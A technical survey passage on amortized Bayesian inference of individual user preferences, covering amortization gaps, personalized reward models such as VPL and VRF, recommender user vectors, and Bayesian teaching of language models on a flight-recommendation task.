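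A growing service also needs estimates for people who were not in the training data. When Rodrigues trained the network on 500 people, its error was 0.670 for those people and 0.883 for new ones. With 10,000 people in training, the two errors were 0.659 and 0.694. Training on more people therefore improves the estimates for new ones, at least if they come from the same population. All the people in these tests were simulated from the model that the network assumed, so the tests don't measure its error on real users who choose in some other way.

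### The amortization gap

The amortization gap, the accuracy that one person loses by sharing a network with everyone else, has an exact definition:

amortization gap = KL(q_network ‖ posterior) − KL(q_best ‖ posterior)

Here q_best is the closest member of the same family to that person's posterior. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) separates this gap from the approximation gap, which is the distance that remains even for q_best. A more flexible family reduces the approximation gap. A better network, or some further fitting for the individual, reduces the amortization gap. (Some authors also use "amortization gap" for errors on data unlike the training simulations, which are a different problem.)

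*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) found that the two gaps were about equal on handwritten digits, but the amortization gap was much larger than the other on colour photographs. Larger networks reduced the amortization gap.

The gap can in principle disappear for the models in this section. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, prove that a single function can give everyone their best q if each person's data depend only on that person's hidden variables and on parameters that everyone shares. In a simple case like the shrinkage example, the function needs three numbers (a slope, an offset and a spread), however many people there are. The proof fails if people influence one another. Two users with identical records but different friends might need different posteriors, but a network that receives only the records must give them the same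 one.

The ideal function is also specific to one dataset. Its offset contains the population average, so if the average changes, the network becomes out of date for everyone, including users whose tastes have not changed.

Part of the gap can come from the way a network pools observations. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that average their inputs, which discards information needed to get the variance right. In theory, the resulting gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of observations n grows, or to 1/n² if the network also averages products of the features. The improvement would matter most for users with a moderate number of choices, since the gap is small for long records either way.

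### A rival without a network

When the likelihood is a formula, the method in *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice* (Zhang, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues, 2026) avoids both the network and the separate optimization. It approximates the log-likelihood of each group's choices with a parabola that has the same height, slope and curvature at one point. A group can be one person or, as in the paper's application, one store. The exponential of the parabola is a bell curve, and multiplying it by the population's bell curve gives a bell-curve posterior by much the same arithmetic as in the shrinkage example. As the fit improves, the program moves the points where the parabolas match the log-likelihoods, at first every 20 steps and later less often.

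Their largest simulations had 10,000 groups. With 1 million choices, the new method took 20 minutes and Rodrigues's network took 87. With 5 million, they took 108 and 470 minutes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method is clearly the most accurate for the standard mixed logit and for a version in which people buy bundles of products. They judge it competitive with separate bell curves for a "nested" version, in which people first choose a category and then a product. They also find it substantially faster than both alternatives.

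The speed comparison is not entirely fair to the network. Zhang and colleagues ran it without a graphics processor or batches, both of which Rodrigues had relied on. Training also stopped after exactly 10,000 steps in all three large simulations, which suggests that it reached a limit before the network had finished learning.

The difference in accuracy is small for predictions but larger for individual posteriors. With 1 million choices, the network's ELBO was lower by 4,348, which is only 0.004 per choice but 0.43 per group. In the four-choice example, the overconfident answer fell short of the true posterior by 0.51.

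In the nested simulation, the new method underestimated the variation between groups by about 29%, while the network captured it well. Such an error increases shrinkage. If the population variance in the earlier example were 0.71 instead of 1, the estimate for the user with a true taste of 3 would fall from 1.67 to 1.41.

Zhang and colleagues then applied their method to 548,647 purchases of pasta at 381 American grocery stores, estimating up to 56 tastes per store for the pasta alone. Letting tastes vary by store raised the accuracy of predictions on held-out purchases from 0.137 to 0.175 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The hierarchy had a level for stores but not for shoppers, so the results don't show how much individual shoppers differ.

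They did not fit the network to these data because the number of purchases per store ranged from 53 to 3,260, which they say makes amortized inference difficult. The design of Rodrigues's network may be part of the reason, because it pools a person's choices by taking the maximum of each feature, which is the same whether someone makes a choice once or ten times. The amount of data per user would vary even more for an assistant.

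### Simulating whole populations

The methods of Rodrigues and of Zhang and colleagues both need a likelihood formula. If there is only a simulator, the network has to learn about the population from simulated examples. *Amortized Bayesian Multilevel Models* (Habermann, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) does this in two stages. One network estimates the population's parameters from summaries of everyone's data. Another takes a draw of those parameters and one member's summary, and outputs a posterior for that member.

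Habermann and colleagues applied the method to air traffic between 16 European countries and the United States, with each country as a member of the population. The estimates agreed with those of Stan, a standard MCMC program. The amount of shrinkage also agreed on 100 simulated datasets. They compared shrinkage because they expect subtle mistakes to appear there first.

Training is difficult to scale because every training example is a whole population. Habermann and colleagues used 100,000 examples with 10 to 30 countries in each, or about 2 million simulated countries in total. The same number of examples with a million users each would require 100 billion simulated users.

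Arruda, Sherry and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Amortized Inference for Large-Scale Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, avoid this with a method called compositional score matching. It relies on a way of combining what each of J people reveals about the population's parameters η:

p(η | x₁, …, x_J) ∝ p(η)^(1−J) × p(η | x₁) × … × p(η | x_J)

Each person's posterior for η includes the prior, so multiplying J posteriors together counts the prior J times. The factor p(η)^(1−J) removes the J − 1 extra copies. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

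A diffusion model fits this well because it produces samples by following the score, the slope of the log probability, and scores can be added across people. The network can therefore learn scores from one simulated person at a time, without ever simulating a population. On real data, the program adds up everyone's scores and uses the total to draw values of η, then draws each person's tastes given those values. It can estimate the total from a random subset of people at each step.

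Adding up scores also adds up their errors. In the shrinkage example, suppose that the population mean is unknown with prior N(0,1) and that each person supplies one observation. If the network's estimate of the population mean from each person is too high by 0.01, the error is negligible compared with the posterior standard deviation of 0.91. Combining the scores of 1,000 people raises the error to 0.06, close to the combined posterior's standard deviation of 0.07. With 100,000 people, the error is still 0.06 but the standard deviation is only 0.007, so the stated interval excludes the true value even though the estimate is close to it.

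Arruda and colleagues ran into related problems. In a simple test, none of the five earlier sampling methods they tried worked with 10,000 observations. They reached 100,000 by damping the summed scores in the early, noisy steps of sampling and restoring them at the end. In a note added after publication, they attribute much of the instability to the distribution from which sampling started. They write that with a standard starting distribution, damping is no longer essential for stability but can still improve calibration.

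The largest comparison with MCMC used a grid of 16,384 simulated time series. MCMC took about nine hours on 64 processor cores, and the new method took a few minutes on one graphics processor. Training the new method used fewer simulations than a full grid contains. But the new method's error in the shared parameters was 0.09, compared with 0.01 for MCMC.

Their largest application was a set of microscope images with more than 250,000 pixels, each treated as a group, and over 750,000 parameters in total. The fitted curves explained 96% of the variation in an average pixel, compared with 92% when they analysed each pixel separately. They report that calibration becomes difficult when there are so many groups that the posterior for the shared parameters is extremely narrow.

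Later work has the same difficulty. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes a trade-off between accuracy and calibration that developers have to tune on test data. *Hierarchical Bayesian inference with compositional score modeling for stellar streams* (2026) sets its damping by trial and error to balance the two. *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026) alternates between updating shared and group-specific parameters during sampling, and was applied to four groups of cells. None of these applications involves human preferences.

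A company could also estimate the population from a random sample of users, then use that estimate as the prior when training a network to infer individual tastes. Braun and McAuliffe advise against sampling because it discards information and can bias the results. The loss of information would be greatest for people with unusual tastes. A sample of 10,000 users would estimate the average taste very precisely but contain only about 13 people with a taste above 3.

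### Recommender systems

Recommender systems already use networks to infer the interests of billions of people. An early design was the variational autoencoder, which Margossian and Blei call the canonical application of amortized variational inference. It consists of an inference network, or encoder, that turns data into a distribution over hidden variables, and a second network that predicts the data from those variables. The ELBO trains both. By 2018, researchers were training such models on records of what people had watched or clicked, so each user had a mean and a spread. (The next section covers reward models for chatbots that use the same objective.)

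*TokenMinds* (Liu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes YouTube's current system, a model adapted from Google's Gemini that has run on all YouTube traffic for more than nine months. The model takes as input a user's most recent few thousand watches and 50 searches, and it is trained to predict what the user will watch in the next 24 hours. Its encoder outputs a user vector of 1,152 numbers, and its decoder outputs 40 short codes, each standing for a kind of video the user may want next. The system computes the vector and codes about once a day, taking roughly a third of a second per user, and the programs that rank videos look them up. In a live test on the home page, adding the codes to rankers that already had the vector raised watch time by 0.10%.

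The system stores no measure of uncertainty about a user. The stored vector takes up 4,608 bytes, exactly enough for 1,152 four-byte numbers, which leaves no space for a variance. The 40 codes represent variety, but they can't distinguish a user who likes both chess and cooking from a user who likes only one of the two, when the system doesn't know which. Liu and colleagues judge the system by watch time and engagement, neither of which requires an uncertainty estimate. A poor recommendation also does little harm, because the user can scroll past it and the system can learn from that.

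*Mosaic* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Meta, in which four families of models produce user vectors that many of the company's ranking programs share. Zheng and colleagues note that models often perform worse for users with short histories. For one family, they randomly shorten the histories in training to match the lengths it will receive in use. This prepares the model for short histories, but its output vector still doesn't indicate how much data went into it.

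## Reward models that infer a user from a few comparisons

YouTube and Meta compute their user vectors from long records of what people watched or clicked. A chatbot may have only a handful of comparisons from a user, and it has to predict how that user will react to new answers. In 2024 Poddar and colleagues adapted the variational autoencoder to this problem in a method called Variational Preference Learning (VPL). VPL takes a few comparisons by one user, called reference choices, and outputs a Gaussian distribution over possible vectors for that user. A reward model then scores answers for that user from the text and the vector.

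### Variational Preference Learning

A language model first turns each answer, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers called an embedding. For each reference choice, a small network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers. An attention layer then merges the results, letting one choice affect how much another counts, and outputs the mean and variance of the bell curve. To score a new answer, the program draws a user vector from the curve, attaches it to the answer's embedding, and passes both through another network that returns the reward.

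Training maximizes the evidence lower bound, with a standard normal distribution as the prior. It uses the same data as an ordinary reward model, plus a record of which choices came from the same person. Developers don't have to list the relevant tastes in advance, as they would for a mixed logit.

Rewards for different users can have very different scales. If one user's rewards run from 0 to 50 and another's from 0 to 1, a system trained to serve both will mostly serve the first. In experiments with simulated robots, Poddar and colleagues replaced the raw reward with a single-user Borda count, which is the average probability, always between 0 and 1, that the user prefers an option to the alternatives.

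The language experiments used simulated users. In a dataset called Pets, two types of user agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree on the order of the other two. On comparisons between those two, a shared reward model predicted 63% of choices and VPL predicted all of them. A harder test used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored chatbot answers on four qualities, including helpfulness and honesty. Each simulated user always prefers the answer with the higher score on one quality. With two types of user, VPL predicted 75% of choices and the shared model 50%. With four types, VPL predicted 61% and the shared model 53%.

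Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which all types agree, so with two types a shared model could hardly do better than chance. The results show that a few answers to survey questions can reveal which of two or four types a user belongs to, which is much easier than placing a real person among millions. The method tolerated some noise and still beat the shared model after the researchers reversed a quarter of the reference choices.

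### When the reward model ignores the user

A reward model that receives a user vector can learn to ignore it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained VPL with two newer language models, of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. With four types of user, the inference network gave every user practically the same bell curve, with both language models and at every weight they tried for the penalty in the evidence lower bound. This problem, called posterior collapse, was already known from other variational autoencoders. VPL's accuracy was 57.0% with the smaller model and 57.1% with the larger, about the same as a shared reward model's 57.1% and 57.4%.

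Kim and Kim suggest two causes. The reward model already has the full text of the prompt and answer, so it can predict many choices without the vector. Reference choices are also noisy and hard to compress, so the vector is unreliable early in training, and the reward model learns to give it little weight. Encoding the user then no longer improves predictions, and the penalty pulls the inference network's output towards the prior.

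Weakening the penalty did not prevent collapse. At the smallest weight tested, 3 × 10⁻⁷, a bell curve with a divergence of 1,000 from the prior would lower the objective by only 0.0003. VPL still collapsed at that weight, even with two types of user, although it had not done so with two types at ten times the weight. A larger language model did not help either. VPL's accuracy on Pets was 99.7% with the 3-billion-parameter model but 75.3% with the 8-billion one.

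Collapse is easy to miss because the system still outputs a user vector and predicts as well as a shared model. One check is to count the entries of the vector whose mean varies noticeably between users. However, the entries can vary without making predictions much better. With two types of user and the larger language model, 91% of the entries varied, but VPL predicted 62.7% of choices correctly and the shared model 62.6%.

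### The swapped-choice test

Kim and Kim also check for collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in all of a user's reference choices, which creates an imaginary user with opposite preferences. A collapsed network outputs the same bell curve for both users. In a working network, the mean changes sign and the variance stays the same.

In the four-choice example, for instance, swapping every pick changes the probabilities of tastes of 2, 0 and −2 from 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01 to 0.01, 0.43 and 0.56. The mean changes from 1.1 to −1.1, and the spread stays the same.

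Swap-guided preference learning, the proposed fix, trains the network to produce this mirror image. An extra loss term is lowest when the real and swapped users' distributions have opposite means and equal variances. A normalizing flow then reshapes the bell curve, using an additional list of numbers from the inference network. Let c be the list for the real user and c′ the list for the swapped one. The flow uses (c − c′)/2, the part of c that reverses under swapping, only to shift the distribution, and (c + c′)/2, the part that stays the same, only to stretch it. Finally, the user vector rescales and shifts the entries of the answer's embedding, whereas VPL just attached the vector to the embedding.

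| Simulated users and language model | Shared reward model | VPL | Swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, 3 billion parameters | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Two types, 8 billion | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types, 3 billion | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Four types, 8 billion | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The repaired method never collapsed in these tests, and it added less than 2% to the training time. Without the flow, the other two changes did not prevent the vector from collapsing. With four types and the larger model, the flow alone reached 59.1%, and adding either of the other changes raised this to 62.1%.

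The mirror image is exact only if a user's choices come entirely from personal taste. Nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, so the swapped user would prefer wrong answers, and the network has to represent this nonexistent person as the opposite of a real one. This may not matter much in practice, since the repaired method still predicted all the choices of the two user types in Pets, even though they share a favourite animal.

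The amount of data per user matters more. When Kim and Kim supplied only two to four reference choices, the lead over the shared model with four types fell from 4.5 points to 1.2. They also note that users may find it a burden to provide separate comparisons at all.

### Variational Reward Factorization

In VPL the reward can depend on the user vector in any way that the network learns. Lee and colleagues restrict this dependence in their method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF). It has a small number of base reward functions that everyone shares, eight or twelve in their experiments, and users differ only in how they weigh them:

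r_user(answer) = w₁φ₁(answer) + … + w_Kφ_K(answer)

Each φ is a base function, and the weights w are positive and add up to one. Training determines what each base function rewards. Lee and colleagues then had a language model describe the users near each one, and it produced labels such as "conversational & natural".

To infer the weights, a language model computes an embedding of the chosen answer and one of the rejected answer for each reference choice. The inference network receives their average, which represents what the comparison was about, and their difference, which represents what the user preferred. It outputs a bell curve with 64 dimensions. If choice i gives mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ in one dimension, VRF multiplies the curves for all the choices together, which gives

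1/v = 1/v₁ + … + 1/v_n

m = v × (m₁/v₁ + … + m_n/v_n)

Choices with a small variance therefore count for more, and each additional choice makes the combined curve narrower.

Each base function also has a bell curve in the same space. VRF measures how far the user's curve is from each of these:

d_k = average over dimensions of (m − m_k)² + (s − s_k)²

where s and s_k are standard deviations. This is the squared Wasserstein distance, averaged over the dimensions. The weight on base function k is proportional to e^(−d_k/T), where T is a constant. Take one dimension, T = 1, and two base functions with means 1 and −1. If the user's mean is 0.5 and all three standard deviations are 0.5, the distances are 0.25 and 2.25, and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

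Suppose the first base function gives a detailed answer 3 more than a brief one, and the second gives it 1 less. The weighted difference M is 2.52, which the Bradley–Terry model would turn into a 93% chance of a detailed pick. VRF also computes V, the weighted variance of the base functions' differences around M, which is 1.68 here. It then uses

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−M/√(1 + πV/8)))

which gives 88%. The more the base functions disagree, the closer the prediction moves to 50% and the less that comparison influences training. Lee and colleagues call this a variance-attenuated loss. If all the weight is on one base function, V is zero and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

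V measures disagreement between base functions, which is different from uncertainty about the user. VRF estimates that uncertainty too, but makes only limited use of it when it predicts. If the user's standard deviation in the example were 1.5 instead of 0.5, both distances would grow by 1, so the weights would stay at 0.88 and 0.12 and the prediction at 88%. Uncertainty about the user changes the weights only if the base functions' curves have different widths, and it then favours the base function whose width is closest to the user's. By contrast, averaging over all plausible tastes in the four-choice example lowered the prediction from 88% to 71%.

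Two more loss terms shape the space. One keeps the base functions' curves apart. The other pulls each user towards a prior made of all these curves, so a user with few choices moves towards a nearby group instead of the population average.

### Reference choices that contradict each other

The product of bell curves can overstate how much is known about an inconsistent user. Suppose two reference choices each give a curve for the user's taste with a variance of 1. If both curves have mean +2, their product has mean +2 and variance 0.5. If one has mean +2 and the other −2, the product has mean 0 but the same variance, because the formula for the variance doesn't contain the means.

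This is correct if the user has one fixed taste and the noise level is known. The variance in the earlier shrinkage example also depended only on the number of observations. But it is wrong for a user who likes detailed medical answers and brief recipes. The combined curve would centre on indifference, with the same stated certainty as for a user who always likes detail.

Within the formula, the network can correct this only by widening the individual terms. For two choices, a combined variance of 2 would require a variance of 4 for each. However, the network processes each choice separately, so it can't detect that two choices conflict. It can only learn that certain kinds of comparison tend to be weak evidence.

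The network may have learned, to some extent, to widen its estimate when a user's choices match several base functions. Lee and colleagues show two real users with ten reference choices each, and the estimate is less certain for the user whose choices match five base functions than for the one whose choices match two. These are illustrations, so they don't show how often the network widens its estimate when it should.

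Processing each comparison separately also makes habits undetectable. If a user picks ten answers only because they were on the left, the variance shrinks as much as it would after ten choices based on taste. VPL's attention layer could in principle detect this pattern if its input included the answers' positions. Still, the product of the individual curves predicted choices slightly better than their plain average, by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

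### Synthetic users and real people

Lee and colleagues tested VRF on both synthetic and real users. The synthetic users come from PersonalLLM, a dataset of 9,402 prompts with eight answers each, all scored by ten existing reward models. Each of the 2,000 synthetic users is a random set of weights on those ten models and prefers whichever answer has the higher weighted score. The real users come from PRISM, in which paid participants talked with chatbots and rated several answers at each turn. Lee and colleagues used 1,246 of these participants and paired each one's highest-rated answer with their lowest-rated. They left half of the users in each dataset out of training.

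| Method | PersonalLLM (synthetic, most diverse setting) | PRISM (real people) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 90.4% | 60.1% |
| VPL | 86.6% | 59.2% |
| VRF | 95.3% | 61.8% |

VRF roughly halved the shared model's errors on synthetic users. On real people it improved accuracy by 1.7 points, or about one more correct prediction in every 59. The results varied by less than a point between training runs, so the gain is probably real, but few users would notice it.

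PersonalLLM favours VRF because each user's reward is a weighted sum of the same ten reward models, as VRF assumes, and users never choose inconsistently. In the most diverse setting, nearly all of a user's weight is usually on one model, so the task is close to identifying that model. Two other methods that use weighted sums did worse than the single model shared by all users, so using a weighted sum isn't sufficient.

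The shared model beat VPL on both datasets. Collapse would explain a tie, but VPL lost by 3.8 points on PersonalLLM. This may be because VPL feeds a randomly drawn vector into the reward model, which adds noise if the vector contains no information.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) also tested VPL on real people, using comparisons on which automated judges disagreed. VPL predicted 58% of choices by PRISM participants. For visitors to Arena, the chatbot comparison site, it predicted 57% with one language model and 55% with a larger one, and the margin of error was almost 6 points.

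Randomness in people's choices can't account for all the errors on PRISM, where VRF's accuracy is 62%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time. If every choice had the same independent chance of matching the person's underlying preference, that chance would be 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A perfect model of those people would therefore predict about 80% of their choices. The PRISM pairs should be easier to predict, because each contains a participant's highest- and lowest-rated answers.

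Larger language models and longer records did little to close the gap. Replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter language model with an 8-billion-parameter one, both trained with a lighter method, raised VRF's accuracy on PRISM from 60.9% to 61.6%. Lee and colleagues also tested VRF on 40 people who had judged summaries of Reddit posts. Each person supplied between 50 and 150 reference choices, but VRF beat the shared model by only 2.0 points. People's tastes may differ less in summaries than in conversation.

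VRF's advantage on PRISM also depends on the variance-attenuated loss and the term that keeps the base functions apart. Removing either one lowered its accuracy to 58.2%, below the shared model's.

Lee and colleagues also used the reward models to pick one of eight chatbot answers for each PRISM participant. VRF's picks did best at every amount of reference data, but another language model that had read the participant's profile judged the answers in the participant's place.

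### The time for a million users

VRF takes 0.6 milliseconds to estimate a new user's weights, and VPL takes 0.2 milliseconds to compute its user vector. Three methods that fit each user separately by gradient steps take 83 to 114 milliseconds. Lee and colleagues conclude that VRF would take about 10 minutes for a million users, while the slowest of the three would take over 30 hours.

These totals are the time per user multiplied by a million, not measurements from a run on a million people. They also leave out the language model's pass over each user's reference choices, which was timed separately. If that pass took 100 milliseconds for every method, the totals would be about 28 hours for VRF and 51 to 59 hours for the others, so VRF would be about twice as fast instead of more than a hundred times as fast. A company could also finish the slowest fitting in about an hour by dividing the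 users among 32 processors.

Frequent updates are a better reason to use VRF, because the program can encode each new choice alone and add it to the two sums in the product formula. VRF also needs little storage per user. At four bytes per number, 64 means and 64 variances take up 512 bytes, a ninth of the size of YouTube's stored vector, and unlike that vector they include a measure of uncertainty.

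### Examples in the prompt and data on the device

A reward model can also adapt without a user vector. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) puts the reference choices in a language model's prompt, followed by the answer it will score. The model outputs a utility and a confidence score for each answer. The difference in utilities determines the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other, as in Bradley–Terry, and the confidence scores set the width of a distribution around that chance.

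On a benchmark covering chat, safety, code and mathematics, the new model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% without any examples. The new model's advantage is that it can adapt to different preferences. When Hong and colleagues reversed the preferences in the examples, it followed the reversed preferences with up to 89% accuracy. The examples came from benchmark datasets, not individual users, so the experiments don't show how well the model would infer one person's taste.

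Its confidence has a weakness similar to that of the product of bell curves, because the distribution width that minimizes the loss doesn't depend on whether the examples agree. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the distribution is as narrow as it would be after N/λ direct observations of the same comparison, where N is the number of examples and λ is a setting the developer chooses. With their preferred λ of 0.1, this is 10 observations for one example and 160 for sixteen, the most they used in training. A trained network may not reach this optimum exactly.

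Some developers may not want to collect users' comparisons. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses federated learning, in which devices keep their data and send only model updates and summaries to a server. VPL is prone to collapse in this setting because each device has few comparisons, often reflecting only one kind of preference. The method replaces the standard normal prior with a mixture of other devices' posteriors, and each device learns which of the others to rely on. The server also sorts users into equal-sized groups, and a loss term pulls each user's vector towards a point assigned to the group. Koo and colleagues report that the method clearly outperforms shared reward models on data where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

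Equal-sized groups could misrepresent a small minority, since the server would have to fill the minority's group with other people. The loss term also pushes the groups apart, so clear clusters after training are weak evidence that users fall into distinct types. The comparisons stay on the device, but the posterior that leaves it summarizes what the user wants and may be more sensitive than the comparisons themselves.

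### How little a few choices reveal

PRISM participants had 5.7 conversations on average. Lee and colleagues had about ten reference choices and nine test choices for each participant absent from training. Many Arena visitors provide even less data. The public Arena data used by Ryan and colleagues contain 33,000 conversations by 13,383 people, or about 2.5 each. Ryan and colleagues kept only people with at least five comparisons, and only comparisons that were contested and suitable for personalization. This left 131 people, about 1%, with a median of seven comparisons. People in both datasets came to a study or website to compare answers, so an assistant's ordinary users may provide even fewer comparisons.

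Many comparisons also don't help distinguish one user from another. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) analyses a population in which half the users always prefer the more helpful answer and half the more honest one. A single choice reveals the user's type if one answer is more helpful and the other more honest, but not if the same answer is better on both counts, because everyone then picks it. If a share c of pairs involves a conflict between the two qualities, the best possible guess of a user's type after n independent choices is wrong with probability (1 − c)ⁿ/2, because the type stays unknown only if none of the n pairs involved a conflict, and a guess is then right half the time.

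If there are only two types of user, who disagree on a quarter of pairs and never choose by mistake, the best guess of a user's type is wrong for 37.5% of users after one choice, 12% after five and 3% after ten. Noisy choices or a wider range of tastes would require more data.

Kobalczyk and colleagues' own reward model is a neural process that pools the reference choices with a Deep Set. In its simplest form, it outputs a single user vector with no measure of uncertainty. They tested it on two simulated types of user who disagree about half of all pairs. The last column of the table gives the result of the formula above for this test, assuming the options are evenly spread.

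| Reference choices | Accuracy of the neural process | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | above 99.9% |

The network needed ten choices to reach the accuracy that perfect inference would reach with about three. In the helpful-or-honest population, the same kind of network came close to the best possible error rate after one choice, so this shortfall isn't inevitable.

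Pairs without conflict also weaken training. On real chatbot answers with simulated users, a network trained with conflict in half the pairs did significantly worse than networks trained with conflict in at least three quarters of them, even when every reference choice in the test involved a conflict. A company that collects ordinary comparisons would therefore learn less about each user, and about how users differ, than it might expect from the number of votes.

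## Language models that infer preferences from a conversation

The reward models in the previous section use a separate network to turn a user's choices into a vector. A language model can adapt to a user without one, because its input text can include a record of the user's earlier choices. The model's weights are the same for everyone, so adapting to a new user takes only a pass through the network, as with the inference networks described so far.

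In one case the parallel is exact. Suppose a developer draws tastes from a prior, simulates a sequence of choices for each taste, and trains a language model to predict every choice from the ones before it. By the same argument as for neural posterior estimation, the loss is lowest when the model's prediction is

P(next choice | earlier choices) = Σ P(next choice | θ) × p(θ | earlier choices)

where the sum runs over all tastes θ. In the four-choice example, this gives a 71% chance that the user picks the next detailed answer, the same figure as averaging over the posterior by hand. The model outputs a prediction and not a posterior, but the prediction depends on the whole posterior.

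This guarantee doesn't apply to ordinary language models, because they learn from text that people wrote for other purposes. Their prior is whatever that text implies about what people usually want, and they may not revise it correctly. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) points out that even after suitable training, a single pass that must serve every possible user may only approximate the posterior.

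### Five rounds of flights

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how well language models revise their estimates of a user's preferences in a flight recommendation task simple enough for exact inference. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all scaled from 0 to 1. A simulated user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each feature and always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to every feature. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and learns which one the user picked. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without revealing the answers.

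The exact Bayesian assistant starts with equal probabilities for all 624 users. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have picked a different flight and rescales the remaining probabilities. For example, if someone picks a $750 flight over flights at $370 and $100, it rules out the user who cares only about saving money. It then averages the weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores best on that average. Its accuracy was 58% after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. Some errors are unavoidable because five choices among three flights can produce only 3⁵ = 243 different records, too few to tell all the users apart.

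Most untrained language models improved little between rounds. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds. The best of the eight models tested, Llama 3 70B, rose from 45% to 58%. People who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users reached 47%.

Asking Gemma to reason step by step made no difference, and neither did extending the conversation to thirty rounds. Part of the problem was that Gemma often failed to act on preferences even when they were available. With the exact assistant's posterior written into the prompt in words, its recommendations were still only 38% accurate.

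Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on 6,240 simulated conversations, ten for each user. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to pick. In the other, it recommended the exact assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. They call training on these guesses Bayesian teaching. The table gives accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

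| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Training took about an hour per model on four graphics processors. Before Bayesian teaching, Gemma was less accurate for users whose preferences were further from those it predicted by default, and the training removed this bias. However, the training conversations covered all 624 users, so this evaluation tested the model on new flights but not on new preferences.

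### Why guesses teach better than answers

In theory, both kinds of training should lead to nearly the same recommendations. A model trained on users' actual picks minimizes its loss by outputting the probability of each pick given the earlier rounds, and the exact assistant would usually recommend the most probable pick too.

The correct answers, though, are much noisier training data than the exact assistant's recommendations. Suppose that, given the earlier rounds, three flights have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of being the user's favourite. The correct answer is the first flight in only half of such conversations, and nothing in the text explains why it differs in the others. The model has to average over many similar conversations to learn that the first flight is the best guess. The exact assistant recommends that flight every time, because its guess depends only on the conversation.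 Noise may not be the whole explanation, since Qiu and colleagues report no significant improvement from training on more conversations.

They also tested two simpler explanations and found evidence against both. The first was that wrong recommendations help by keeping the model from memorizing its training data. But when the researchers replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, roughly matching the exact assistant's error rate, Gemma reached only 45% after five rounds. The second was that the exact assistant's guesses convey the right prior, because it treated all users as equally likely, as they were in the simulation. But Gemma still reached 66% when its teacher started from a prior opposite to Gemma's own expectations, compared with 61% when it was trained on correct answers.

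### Hotels, shopping and human users

Training on flights improved performance on other tasks. For simulated hotel bookings, Gemma's accuracy after five rounds was 37% without this training, 53% after training on correct flight answers and 66% after Bayesian teaching on flights. An exact assistant for hotels scored 81%.

A shopping task came closer to what a real assistant does, with real product descriptions and simulated users who wanted, for instance, a machine-washable shirt in size XL. An exact Bayesian assistant would be hard to build for this task because there are so many possible preferences and they are hard to specify. Bayesian teaching on flights raised Gemma's shopping accuracy from 54% to 73%, compared with 84% after training directly on shopping. This transfer from flights to shopping is the best argument for doing the inference in a language model, since open conversation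 has no exact model either.

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people, who rated their preferences for each flight feature and then made five choices. Only 60% of the choices matched the stated preferences, and every system was much less accurate than with simulated users. The untrained models did well from the start, because most people want cheap flights, but they didn't improve with more choices. The models with Bayesian teaching did improve, and they beat both the exact assistant and, in at least some model families, their untrained versions.

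The exact assistant probably lost because its likelihood gives zero probability to any taste that a single choice contradicts. If a user makes a mistake on one choice in ten, the chance of at least one mistake in five choices is 41%, and after a mistake the assistant can never recover the user's true taste. A Bradley–Terry likelihood would only make that taste less probable. In simulations where users picked the wrong flight between 10% and 60% of the time, Gemma with Bayesian teaching again beat the exact assistant. A fairer comparison would use an exact assistant whose likelihood allows for mistakes.

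### What the trained model computes

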